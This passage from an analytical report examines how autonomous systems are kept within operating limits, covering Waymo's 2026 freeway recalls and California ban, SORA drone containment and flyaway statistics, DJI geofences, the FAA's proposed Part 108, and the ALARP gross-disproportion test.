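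The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. No one had been hurt and no car had hit anything, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. As with the flood, NHTSA (2026) recorded the restriction as the interim measure.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started to reopen freeways on 25 June, 37 days after it had closed them. By 29 June all its driverless cars had the update. Waymo changed both the software and the way it runs the fleet:

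- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards.
- The software slows a car that may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo's operations staff identify planned work zones in advance and try to keep cars out of them.
- Remote assistants can do more to help a car that has got in anyway.

Road authorities schedule most large work zones, so Waymo can take those roads off the map before a car sets out, provided it gets the schedule in time and the crew keeps to it. If a crew closes a lane early or moves its cones, the car has to rely on its own perception, as it does for any other unexpected hazard on a permitted road.

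### The autumn incursions and the California ban

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing, as quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

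California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its decision on two events in the Bay Area. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates them to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In the second, Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using their cars to slow all the lanes behind them. A Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it.

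The dates don't quite match, but the three cars near Burlingame may be the three that the recall documents place on 9 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), published on 17 November, put the Burlingame event in the previous week. Either way, three cars drove into a closure on 9 November after Waymo had installed its latest update, so the update of 6 November had failed within days.

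On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, noted that Waymo had already gone through restrictions and corrective actions after the events of 18 May. That history seems to have mattered more than any single event. In May Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways on its own initiative, decided that the problem was fixed, and put them back.

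California wrote the freeway ban into Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a person in the car. To get the ban lifted, it must show that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The article gives no timeline for lifting the ban, and the condition sets no numerical threshold for "reliably".

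Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It said it wanted to "evaluate our performance".

### Waymo's reply

Waymo responded that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame and no car had hit anything. It described the episodes as largely isolated and said it was working with the state to resume. It also often cites its record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

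That record is strong, but it is mostly irrelevant to the ban. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, as the domain-matched benchmarks described earlier generally do. A fleet could be far safer than human drivers on city streets and still drive badly around traffic cones on a freeway.

The description "isolated" is harder to accept. Waymo has reported 13 entries into closed freeway lanes in spring and 11 in autumn, across at least two metropolitan areas, and has now filed two recalls over them. The entries did tend to come in groups, and 12 of the 13 in spring happened on two days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake, so if one car mishandles a layout of signs and cones, the next probably will too. Human drivers vary more, so the driver behind a confused one may well read the signs correctly.

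Twenty-four entries without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to about 12% per entry. The true upper limit is higher, because this calculation treats the entries as independent, and entries by cars that followed one another into the same closure on the same night were not.

The people most exposed to this risk also differ from those in Waymo's statistics. Road workers on foot, whom the state named in its reasons for the ban, have no car to protect them and gain nothing from a fleet's lower crash rate on city streets. But the ban moves some trips onto ordinary streets, where crashes are usually more frequent per mile than on freeways, and returns others to human drivers. Nobody can calculate the net effect without Waymo's freeway crash rate, which the company's headline figures don't include.

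### The November recalls

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for manually directed traffic on 6 November.

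Press reports differ on the number of cars recalled. Rivers, who worked from the recall documents, gives 4,488 for each recall, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that figure is from the work-zone recall in June, so 4,488 is almost certainly right for November.

| Recall | Defect | Cars | What Waymo did |
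|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026, May 2026 | Drives into flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Excluded risky times and places the same day; final remedy to follow |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software and reopened |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Took the cars off freeways; still working on the remedy |
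| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Responds wrongly to officers' hand signals | 4,488 | Updated the software before filing |

The totals rise mostly because the fleet was growing, though the June recall covered only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a driver.

Waymo restricted its cars' domain in three of the four cases but not for hand signals, probably because it is hard to predict where an officer will direct traffic. Freeways have clear boundaries on a map and floods are usually forecast, but an officer may start directing traffic at any junction after a crash or a power cut. To avoid officers, a company would have to keep its cars out of most of the city, so it can only address this hazard by improving how the cars drive.

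School buses are another such hazard, and Waymo's record with them is worse. Its cars have repeatedly passed buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company issued a software update in late 2025, but most of the violations happened after it said the fix was in place. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars into whether the update had failed. School buses run at known hours on known routes, so operators could keep robotaxis off those streets at those hours until they had shown that an update worked, but they would lose rides at one of the busiest times of day.

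### Reopening after a fix

A company can close a road to its whole fleet in a day because the only risk of closing it unnecessarily is lost rides. Reopening the road is a much harder decision because passengers and road workers share the risk that the fix doesn't work.

Waymo resumed freeway service nine days after it began installing the June update. It had presumably tested the new software beforehand, but the public service was the first large test in ordinary traffic with no one at the wheel. By November, the service had revealed at least eleven failures that earlier testing had missed.

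The June update clearly didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, when the recalled population was about 16% larger. This is a fall of roughly 30% per car per day, which could easily be chance with numbers this small. The comparison also leaves out the most important quantity, which is how many miles the cars drove on freeways, or better still how many work zones they met. Both could have grown a lot as Waymo added cities, and in that case the update helped considerably.

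All of this evidence comes from one company. No similar fleet kept driving on the freeways through May and June with the old software, so it is impossible to tell how many entries the restriction prevented. Waymo also changed its software, maps and operating rules at about the same time, so the effects of these changes can't be separated. The company wrote the chronologies itself, although federal law requires it to report defects and the DMV has its own information on some of the events.

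The return to San Antonio looks like a better model than the return to the freeways. Waymo took five months there, changed the weather alerts and the flood detection, and then ran the cars without customers before reopening. But a few weeks of driving without customers test the fix only if it rains hard in those weeks. A serious flood might come once or twice a year, while a Bay Area freeway has lane closures most nights. Waymo could have collected evidence about cones much faster than about floods, but it allowed less time for it.

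Since November, the decision to reopen California's freeways to Waymo's robotaxis has rested with the state's DMV rather than the company. The DMV has less reason to hurry, because the state loses no fares while the freeways stay closed to them. But it will depend on evidence that Waymo gathers, and it is not obvious how to interpret that evidence. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which at least lets the fleet keep learning about freeway conditions. A good specialist will take over before the car reaches the cones, so a test log showing no entries into closed lanes would be very weak evidence that the car can avoid them on its own. The state would need to see every takeover near a work zone, with a reconstruction of what the car would have done next.

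## How drones are confined to a block of airspace, and how they leave it

A drone that loses its navigation or radio link may keep flying until it hits something or its battery runs out, whereas a robotaxi at the edge of its domain can usually brake to a stop. The drone may also pass over people who have nothing to do with the flight. Aviation authorities therefore limit how often a drone may leave its approved block of airspace, taking into account who lives outside it. The road rules described earlier set no such limit for cars.

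European and British authorities mostly use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS (2024), a group of national aviation authorities, published version 2.5. European operators follow a slightly changed edition, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has its own edition.

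SORA is for flights that are too risky for the general rules on small drones but not risky enough to need the certification that airliners go through. Its target on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people not involved in the flight. In the air, the target is fewer than one collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mostly responsible for keeping clear of each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aircraft do.

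### Drawing the boundaries

Suppose an operator wants to inspect a kilometre of power line across farmland. The drone is a multicopter that measures 2 metres between its outermost blade tips, has a top speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h) and will fly out of the pilot's sight. The operator has to draw four zones, one inside the next.

| Zone | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal flight | A corridor 1 km long, 60 m wide and 60 m high |
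| Contingency volume | Room to correct a deviation | Another 20 m at the sides, ends and top |
| Ground risk buffer | Ground where a drone that gets out should come down | A strip 80 m wide |
| Adjacent area | Ground where the drone might crash if it flies away | Everything else within 5 km |

The flight geography and the contingency volume make up the operational volume. A drone in the contingency volume is already in an abnormal situation, and the crew has to bring it back. The example uses 20 metres because a drone flying at an inspection speed of 8 m/s, which takes a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², travels about 19 metres before it stops.

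JARUS classifies any drone outside the operational volume as out of control, even if it still responds to commands. The crew should start its emergency procedures at the boundary, and these may include ending the flight immediately.

The standard width of the buffer comes from the 1:1 rule in the CAA's *Containment requirements*, which makes the buffer at least as wide as the operational volume is high. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at height *h* and speed *v* would fall for √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.8 m/s², and land *v*√(2*h*/*g*) metres further on. From 80 metres at 20 m/s, it would fall for about 4 seconds and land 81 metres away, almost exactly the 80 metres the rule requires. From 30 metres at the same speed, it would land 49 metres away, but the rule requires only 30. The 1:1 rule is therefore weakest for low, fast flights.

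Drones with wings or parachutes can travel much further. A drone that glides 10 metres for every metre of height would cover 800 metres from the top of the example volume. A drone that descends under a parachute at 5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind would drift 160 metres. The CAA may ask for a wider buffer in such cases. It accepts a narrower one for a multicopter if the operator justifies it with a calculation of the fall.

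The adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. A drone with a top speed of 20 m/s covers 3.6 km in that time, so the minimum applies. In EASA's worked example, a drone that flies at 30 m/s has an adjacent area extending 5.4 km. The maximum applies only to top speeds above about 194 m/s. The three-minute limit is a convention, and a drone that flew off at 20 m/s with 20 minutes of battery left could get 24 km away.

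British applicants send the regulator the coordinates of their volume and explain how they calculated the buffer. The regulator then works out the adjacent area itself, according to the CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*. JARUS warns authorities about applicants who enlarge the operational volume with land they don't intend to use, to change what counts as adjacent. For example, an operator could stretch the volume over empty moorland to lower the average population around it.

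### How population sets the assurance level

The operator next looks up a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the number of people below. The table gives the classes for the three smallest drone sizes.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except those involved | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
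| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

A drone must be within both the size limit and the speed limit of its column, so a 1-metre drone that can fly at 30 m/s goes in the middle column. The speed is the fastest the designer allows, even if the operator plans to fly slowly. The population figure is the highest density anywhere in the operational volume or the buffer. If the farmland in the example has at most 40 people per km², the 2-metre drone is in class 4.

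Operators can then lower the class with protective measures, and each point they take off corresponds to a reduction in risk of about 90%. Using a drone too light to break through the roof of a house takes off one point, because many of the people below will be indoors. Flying when few people are about can take off one or two points, and so can reducing the force of the impact, for instance with a parachute. In the example, the point for roofs brings the class down to 3.

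The air has a separate scale, from a (crewed aircraft almost never fly there) to d (they often do). Suppose the authority puts the air over the farmland in class b. The ground and air classes each set a minimum assurance level from I to VI, and the higher of the two applies. This level, which JARUS calls the SAIL, determines how much the operator has to prove.

| Minimum assurance level | Final ground risk class | Air class |
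|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or lower | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

The inspection flight is at level II. JARUS says the levels are not quantitative, but Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, gives a rate for each in its *Alternative Means of Compliance*. At level I the operator may lose control of the drone once in 10 flight hours, at level II once in 100, and so on down to once in a million at level VI.

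These rates give a rough idea of what share of crashes in each class can be fatal without exceeding the target of one death per million hours. Class 5 requires at least level IV, which allows one loss of control in 10,000 hours, so the target is met if no more than about 1 crash in 100 kills somebody. For class 3, the limit is about 1 crash in 10,000.

The assurance level then sets how strictly the operator has to meet 17 safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link. One resembles an operational design domain for weather, because the operator has to define measurable environmental limits and keep to them. Up to level III, operators in Europe can mostly meet the design-related objectives with declarations, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). At level IV, EASA has to verify the drone's design, and levels V and VI require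 a type certificate.

Where the operator draws the boundary can therefore change the assurance level. If the power line passes over a village with 1,000 people per km², the densest part of the route puts the whole flight in class 6. Roofs reduce that to 5, but the assurance level still rises from II to IV. The operator could instead end the flight geography 100 metres before the first house, which leaves room for the contingency volume and the buffer. This reduces the risk, because the drone no longer flies over the village. However, somebody still has to inspect the last stretch of the line, perhaps from a helicopter or a ladder, and SORA does not include the risk of that work.

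### How the neighbours set the containment requirement

If the flight stops short of the village, the village becomes part of the adjacent area, where it counts differently. Containment means the technical and procedural measures that keep a drone inside its operational volume and buffer. SORA has three levels of containment, and the required level depends on the drone, the assurance level and the people in the adjacent area. For drones of up to 3 metres that can't break through a roof, the requirements are as follows.

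| Assurance level | Under 5,000 people per km² nearby | Under 50,000 per km² nearby | A crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 within 1 km | A larger crowd within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Low | Medium | High | Outside SORA |
| III | Low | Low | Medium | Outside SORA |
| IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| V and VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The first two columns assume that no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre. The requirement falls as the assurance level rises because an operator at a high level has already shown that it rarely loses control.

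For the adjacent area, JARUS uses the average population density instead of the highest, reasoning that a runaway drone could go in any direction for any length of time. Averaging greatly reduces the effect of a nearby town. The adjacent area in the example covers about 90 km², so it would need about 450,000 inhabitants to average 5,000 per km². A town of 100,000 next to the power line gives an average of about 1,100 per km², for which low containment is enough.

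Averaging population density over an area would also hide a full stadium, so crowds have a separate rule. Traficom worked through three Swiss examples for the previous version of SORA. In one, Zurich's Street Parade, with about 200,000 visitors, and a busy shopping area increase the average density within a kilometre of the flight about tenfold, from 4,936 to 49,683 people per km². In another, a stadium with 30,000 spectators in an already dense district increases it only from 9,031 to 15,893. A tenfold increase in density raises the ground risk class by one, so a threshold of 40,000 people looks reasonable, though a stadium beside open fields would multiply the average density by more.

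The British criteria show what each level of containment requires.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits from the operational volume | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 flight hours | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 flight hours | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| After an exit | End the flight immediately | End the flight immediately | End the flight immediately |
| Width of the buffer | Normally the 1:1 rule | Calculated from likely failures, weather and the drone's behaviour | As for medium |
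| Exits from the buffer | No requirement | No single failure may cause one | No single failure may cause one |

Operators can also satisfy the first criterion without giving a number. For low and medium containment, they can show that no "probable" single failure would take the drone out of its volume, where "probable" means it will happen at least once in the drone's working life. At the high level, they have to rule out failures that are unlikely in one drone's life but would happen several times across all drones of that type.

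The largest practical step is from low to medium containment, because ensuring that no single failure can take the drone beyond the buffer generally requires a second, independent system. The CAA accepts a separate flight termination system that ends the flight when the drone leaves its volume, a backup flight controller that brings the drone down in a controlled way, a tether, or a fail-safe monitor that reacts when something essential such as navigation fails. EASA accepts an operator's own declaration as evidence for low containment, but for high containment it requires the authority or a third party to check the evidence before the first flight.

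### From exits to flyaways

A flyaway is a drone that leaves its operational volume and keeps going. JARUS's assumptions about how often this happens appear in a white paper by critics of them, Franken, Metz and Zuidhof (2025), in *Probability of a UAS Flyaway*. For a drone with low containment, JARUS multiplied two probabilities:

1 exit per 1,000 flight hours × 10% chance that flight termination fails = 1 flyaway per 10,000 flight hours

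Traficom reaches the same figure another way. It assumes that up to ten types of failure could each send a drone out of its volume once in 10,000 hours, which makes one exit per 1,000 hours. It then estimates that 90% of the drones come down in the buffer, because of gravity and the pilot's attempts to end the flight. Neither calculation uses counts of real flyaways, so their agreement adds little support.

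The assumed flyaway rate explains the containment thresholds. At 5,000 people per km², a 2-metre drone is in class 6, or 5 after accounting for roofs, and about 1 crash in 100 kills someone. One flyaway per 10,000 hours then causes one death per million hours, which is the target. At ten times the density, flyaways have to be ten times rarer, and the operator needs medium containment. If the true flyaway rate is much lower than JARUS assumed, the thresholds are too strict by the same factor.

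JARUS considers low containment generally sufficient for any neighbouring airspace, provided that the crew ends the flight as soon as the drone leaves its block. Traficom tested this on a hard case, a drone flying just north of the Las Vegas airport. It multiplied the flyaway rate by a 25% chance that the drone heads for the airliners' flight paths, the 40 seconds it needs to cross them, the frequency of encounters there, the chance that an encounter leads to a collision, and the chance that a collision kills someone. This gave about 0.3 fatal collisions per billion flight hours.

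Traficom concluded that this meets the target of one collision per billion hours. But the target counts all collisions, and Traficom meets it only by assuming that nine out of ten kill nobody. Without that assumption, the rate is 2.75 per billion hours, nearly three times the target. The rate is still low, and few drones fly in such a place. Traficom gives the example of 1,000 drones circling Helsinki airport without a break, which would lead to one collision in about 41 years.

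### The Dutch operators' figures

Franken, Metz and Zuidhof collected safety statistics for DCRO, the Dutch trade association for professional drone operators. The statistics came from 37 members, some of whose records went back to 2011, and four large foreign operators. The operators reported one flyaway in about 1.41 million flight hours. At JARUS's assumed rate, there would have been about 141.

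The operators had counted flights rather than hours, so Franken and colleagues divided the number of flights by three, assuming an average flight of 20 minutes. They give the flyaway rate as 1.4 per million hours, but one event in 1.41 million hours is 0.7 per million, so they seem to have made an error that weakened their own case by overstating the rate. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. By the formula used earlier for robotaxi crashes, its upper limit is about 3.4 per million hours at 95% confidence, which is still 30 times lower than the assumed 100 per million.

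Franken and colleagues also obtained figures from DJI, the Chinese company whose drones most of these operators fly. The figures cover exits from the operational volume, not flyaways, and range from 0.7 to 3.2 per 100,000 hours for six professional models. The average is 1.75 per 100,000 hours, or one exit in about 57,000 hours. Franken and colleagues round this to one in 100,000 and conclude that JARUS's figure is 100 times too high, though by DJI's numbers it is about 57 times too high.

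Franken and colleagues then take 10% of DJI's exit rate, which gives 1.75 flyaways per million hours, and note that this is close to the operators' figure. The 10% is JARUS's assumption, so their comparison relies on part of the reasoning they dispute.

The association lists several objections it had already heard, including that operators and manufacturers have an interest in underreporting flyaways. If flyaways are as rare as the association says, its members can avoid buying termination systems. It also asks EASA to stop considering the ground risk in the adjacent area for professional operators. In 2016 it also used its statistics to persuade Dutch regulators to let drones fly within 25 metres of major highways instead of 150.

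Underreporting alone could close the gap only if operators left out 140 flyaways for every one they reported. DJI's figures are harder to assess because Franken and colleagues don't explain how DJI counted exits, and a manufacturer can count them only if it knows where each customer drew the boundary. They also describe the basis for one model as 5.4 million flight hours in one place and 5.4 million flights in another, which could change the rate by a factor of three.

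A better reason for caution is that the limit and the Dutch figures measure different things. The limit of one exit per 1,000 hours is the worst performance that a regulator will accept, and the thresholds have to be safe for a new design that only just meets it. The Dutch figures are averages for trained crews flying mostly mature models from one manufacturer. SORA also applies to aircraft of up to 40 metres and 200 m/s, which these data don't cover.

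The operators' strongest practical argument is that a termination system can itself cause crashes. Suppose one misfires once in 10,000 hours and drops the drone on farmland, where about 1 crash in 10,000 kills somebody. Such crashes would kill one person per 100 million flight hours. If flyaways happen at JARUS's rate and end in suburbs where 1 crash in 100 is fatal, a system that stops them all would save 100 lives over the same number of hours. At the Dutch rate of 0.7 flyaways per million hours, it would save 0.7 lives, slightly fewer than the misfires would take. The case for the equipment therefore depends heavily on the disputed flyaway rate.

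Franken and colleagues challenged their critics to produce better data and asked for compulsory, uniform reporting of incidents and flight hours. No regulator appears to have answered with data of its own. Eight months later, EASA adopted SORA 2.5 with JARUS's containment tables unchanged. It would make sense to keep the strict assumptions for unproven drones and let operators with good records count those records in their favour. JARUS already allows an alternative calculation of the risk in the adjacent area, but wants operators to use it only in limited cases because of the extra work. Compulsory reporting would be the best way to settle the question, and regulators that set limits per flight hour have no obvious reason not to collect flight hours.

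### Pilots who never asked for permission

All of this applies to operators who submit their plans to an authority. Many breaches come from people who don't, because they either don't know the rules or ignore them. For these flights, the main technical barrier has been the geofence, which prevents a drone from taking off in a forbidden zone or stops it at the edge.

DJI built geofences into its consumer drones more than a decade ago, though no law required it. Owners could unlock some zones by confirming that they had permission. In January 2025, DJI replaced the flight locks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. It argued that pilots are ultimately responsible for their flights. DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, criticised the change and thought it would matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules.

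The locks also stopped people with a good reason to fly near an airport, such as surveyors and fire crews, until somebody unlocked the zone. But a warning works only if the pilot reads and obeys it, so when DJI replaced the locks with warnings, it moved from an automatic safeguard to a rule, which is much lower in the hierarchy of controls. Tesla's drivers had shown how weak that kind of limit can be. DJI could have compromised by keeping the locks around airports and making them quicker to open for people with permission.

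On 9 January 2025, four days before DJI's announcement, one of the company's small drones hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire near Los Angeles. The aircraft landed safely with a hole in its wing, but repairs kept it on the ground for several days while the fires burned. The drone's pilot had launched it in Santa Monica, flown it more than 2 km towards the fire and lost sight of it. He later pleaded guilty to unsafe operation. His lawyer said that he had relied on the geofence in DJI's app and that it had failed.

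The collision isn't evidence against removing the locks, because they were still in place. But it does point to a weakness in them, since authorities close the airspace around a wildfire at short notice and a geofence helps only if the drone receives the closure in time. If the lawyer's account is right, the lock may even have made the pilot less careful, as Autopilot did with some drivers.

Data on such breaches are poor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for years counted more than 100 reported drone sightings near airports each month. Most of these reports come from pilots who glimpsed something from a fast aircraft, and some of the objects were probably not drones. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from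 about a dozen in 2017.

That is roughly ten drones per game. Part of the increase is probably due to better detection equipment, since it's unlikely that only a dozen drones came near the stadiums in all of 2017. All 2,800 came while DJI's locks were still in force in the United States, so many pilots were getting past the locks, flying other makes, or flying where the locks did not apply. These figures don't include the total number of flights nearby, so they can't show whether breaches are becoming more common per flight.

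Authorities can also enforce the boundary from the ground. Until recently, only a few federal agencies could legally jam, intercept or disable a drone. The Safer Skies Act, part of the 2026 defence authorisation law, extended this power to state and local authorities, though CSIS considers it an open question whether they can use it effectively. Congress called in 2016 for a procedure that would let owners of certain fixed sites request drone restrictions above them, and the FAA (2026) proposed one in May. More restricted zones will help little against pilots who don't check for them, especially now that the most common drones no longer stay out of them automatically.

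### The proposed American rule

The United States has no general equivalent of SORA for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under the current rules, Part 107, most commercial operators need an individual waiver for these flights. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace the waivers with a standing set of requirements.

Under the proposed Part 108, manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards and set domain limits on speed, weather, range and flying time, according to *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. Operators would have to stay within those limits. The drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company, which would employ supervisors and flight coordinators.

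The proposal divides the ground below into five categories by population density, from Category 1 (sparsest) to Category 5 (densest). Requirements get stricter as density rises, and drones could not fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and sports events. This resembles SORA's ground risk classes, but the proposal also uses population to decide where drones must be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. They would need this ability only over Category 5 areas or in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C).

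CSIS objects that the number of people on the ground is a poor guide to the number of aircraft in the air. A crop-spraying plane or a rescue helicopter may fly low over almost empty country, while some densely populated districts have very little low-level traffic, so the proposed rule could require too much equipment in some places and too little in others. The criticism seems right. SORA avoids the problem by classifying ground risk and air risk separately. Under SORA, a drone over farmland still needs some means of detecting other aircraft if the airspace is in air risk class b, however few people live below.

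Drone manufacturers dislike even the limited requirement. They would prefer more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters, but private pilots' organisations say that many older planes can't reasonably be fitted with them and that drones should avoid other aircraft. The proposal leans towards the manufacturers. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, under certain conditions, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. Aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports would be exempt, as would those in Class B or C airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Other pilots would have to avoid something a metre or two wide that may be very hard to see.

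The FAA also seems to have had doubts. In January 2026 it asked for more comments on transmitters and right of way in a notice titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones would communicate and avoid each other.

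The FAA has not yet published the final rule. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 without making the text public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), and on 3 December the rule was still under review. The legal deadline is 7 December, 16 months after the proposal, which the FAA published almost a year later than Congress required.

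## How narrow the limits should be

Drone operators in Europe can use a published numerical target to work out how far to stay from a village, but companies and regulators that set limits for cars mostly have no such number. If a robotaxi company closes a hilly district to its cars in freezing rain, it prevents some crashes but turns away some passengers, and somebody has to decide whether the added safety is worth the lost trips. British courts have had a general test for such decisions since 1949, called ALARP, which requires a company to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

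### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a Court of Appeal case about miners' underground roads. The Coal Mines Act 1911 obliged mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to a 2017 summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a measure only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner also had to make this comparison before the accident, a requirement quoted in *ALARP* (Bampton, 2025).

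The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the test to its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Inspectors presume that a company should adopt a safety measure unless the company shows otherwise. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

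An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure when its benefit *B* exceeds its cost *C*. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless

*C* > *F* × *B*

*F* is the disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. HSE's nuclear inspectors took their starting figures from the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

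What counts as a high risk depends on a second set of numbers, which HSE published in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop or change the activity, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
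| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty remains |

HSE calls these guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and says that the upper limits rarely matter in practice because most industries do much better.

### The test applied to a domain limit

Suppose that closing the hilly district in freezing rain would prevent one death every 50 years on average. At £2 million per death avoided, the benefit is £40,000 a year. The closure would cost the company £300,000 a year in lost service, after subtracting the running costs it saves, as HSE requires. That is 7.5 times the benefit, so the company has to close the district if it must accept costs of up to 10 times the benefit, but not if the limit is 3 times.

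The risk figure is the least reliable of these invented numbers, because it describes how the system would drive in conditions where it has hardly driven. The table shows the effect of a tenfold error in that figure.

| True risk (deaths a year) | Value of the deaths avoided | Cost divided by benefit | Must the company close the district at factor 3? | At factor 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | £4,000 | 75 | No | No |
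| 0.02 | £40,000 | 7.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | £400,000 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |

Much smaller errors would also change the answer. At a factor of 10, it changes if the true risk is below 0.015, only a quarter less than the estimate. Showing by driving alone that the risk is that low would take 200 million miles without a death, or 200 years at a million miles a year in freezing rain. HSE advises companies to vary their assumptions and check whether the answer holds, especially when they use the analysis to reject a measure. Here it wouldn't hold, so the calculation can't settle the question.

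How narrow the limits should be also depends on who bears the risk. If 0.02 deaths a year are spread over a city of 100,000 people, each person's risk is 1 in 5 million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. If the same risk falls on 100 road workers, each worker's risk is 1 in 5,000 a year. That is well under HSE's upper limit for workers, and with a factor of 3 the company could keep the district open. But it is twice the upper limit for the public, which would rule out the driving regardless of cost. The public limit seems the right one, because HSE wrote it for people on whom somebody else imposes a risk, and the robotaxi company doesn't employ the road workers.

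### A test under revision

Lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion has to be "gross". In 2011 the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called that requirement "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which asks only for what is reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) cites him in support of a simpler test of proportionality. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, proposed such a test to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which adopted a nearly identical version in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*.

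The proposed test would also consider whether a measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". This wording would weigh against domain limits more than almost any other control, because they work by stopping the activity, while most safety measures, such as a guard on a machine, let it continue. In the example, a factor close to 1 would also leave the district open unless the true risk was several times the estimate.

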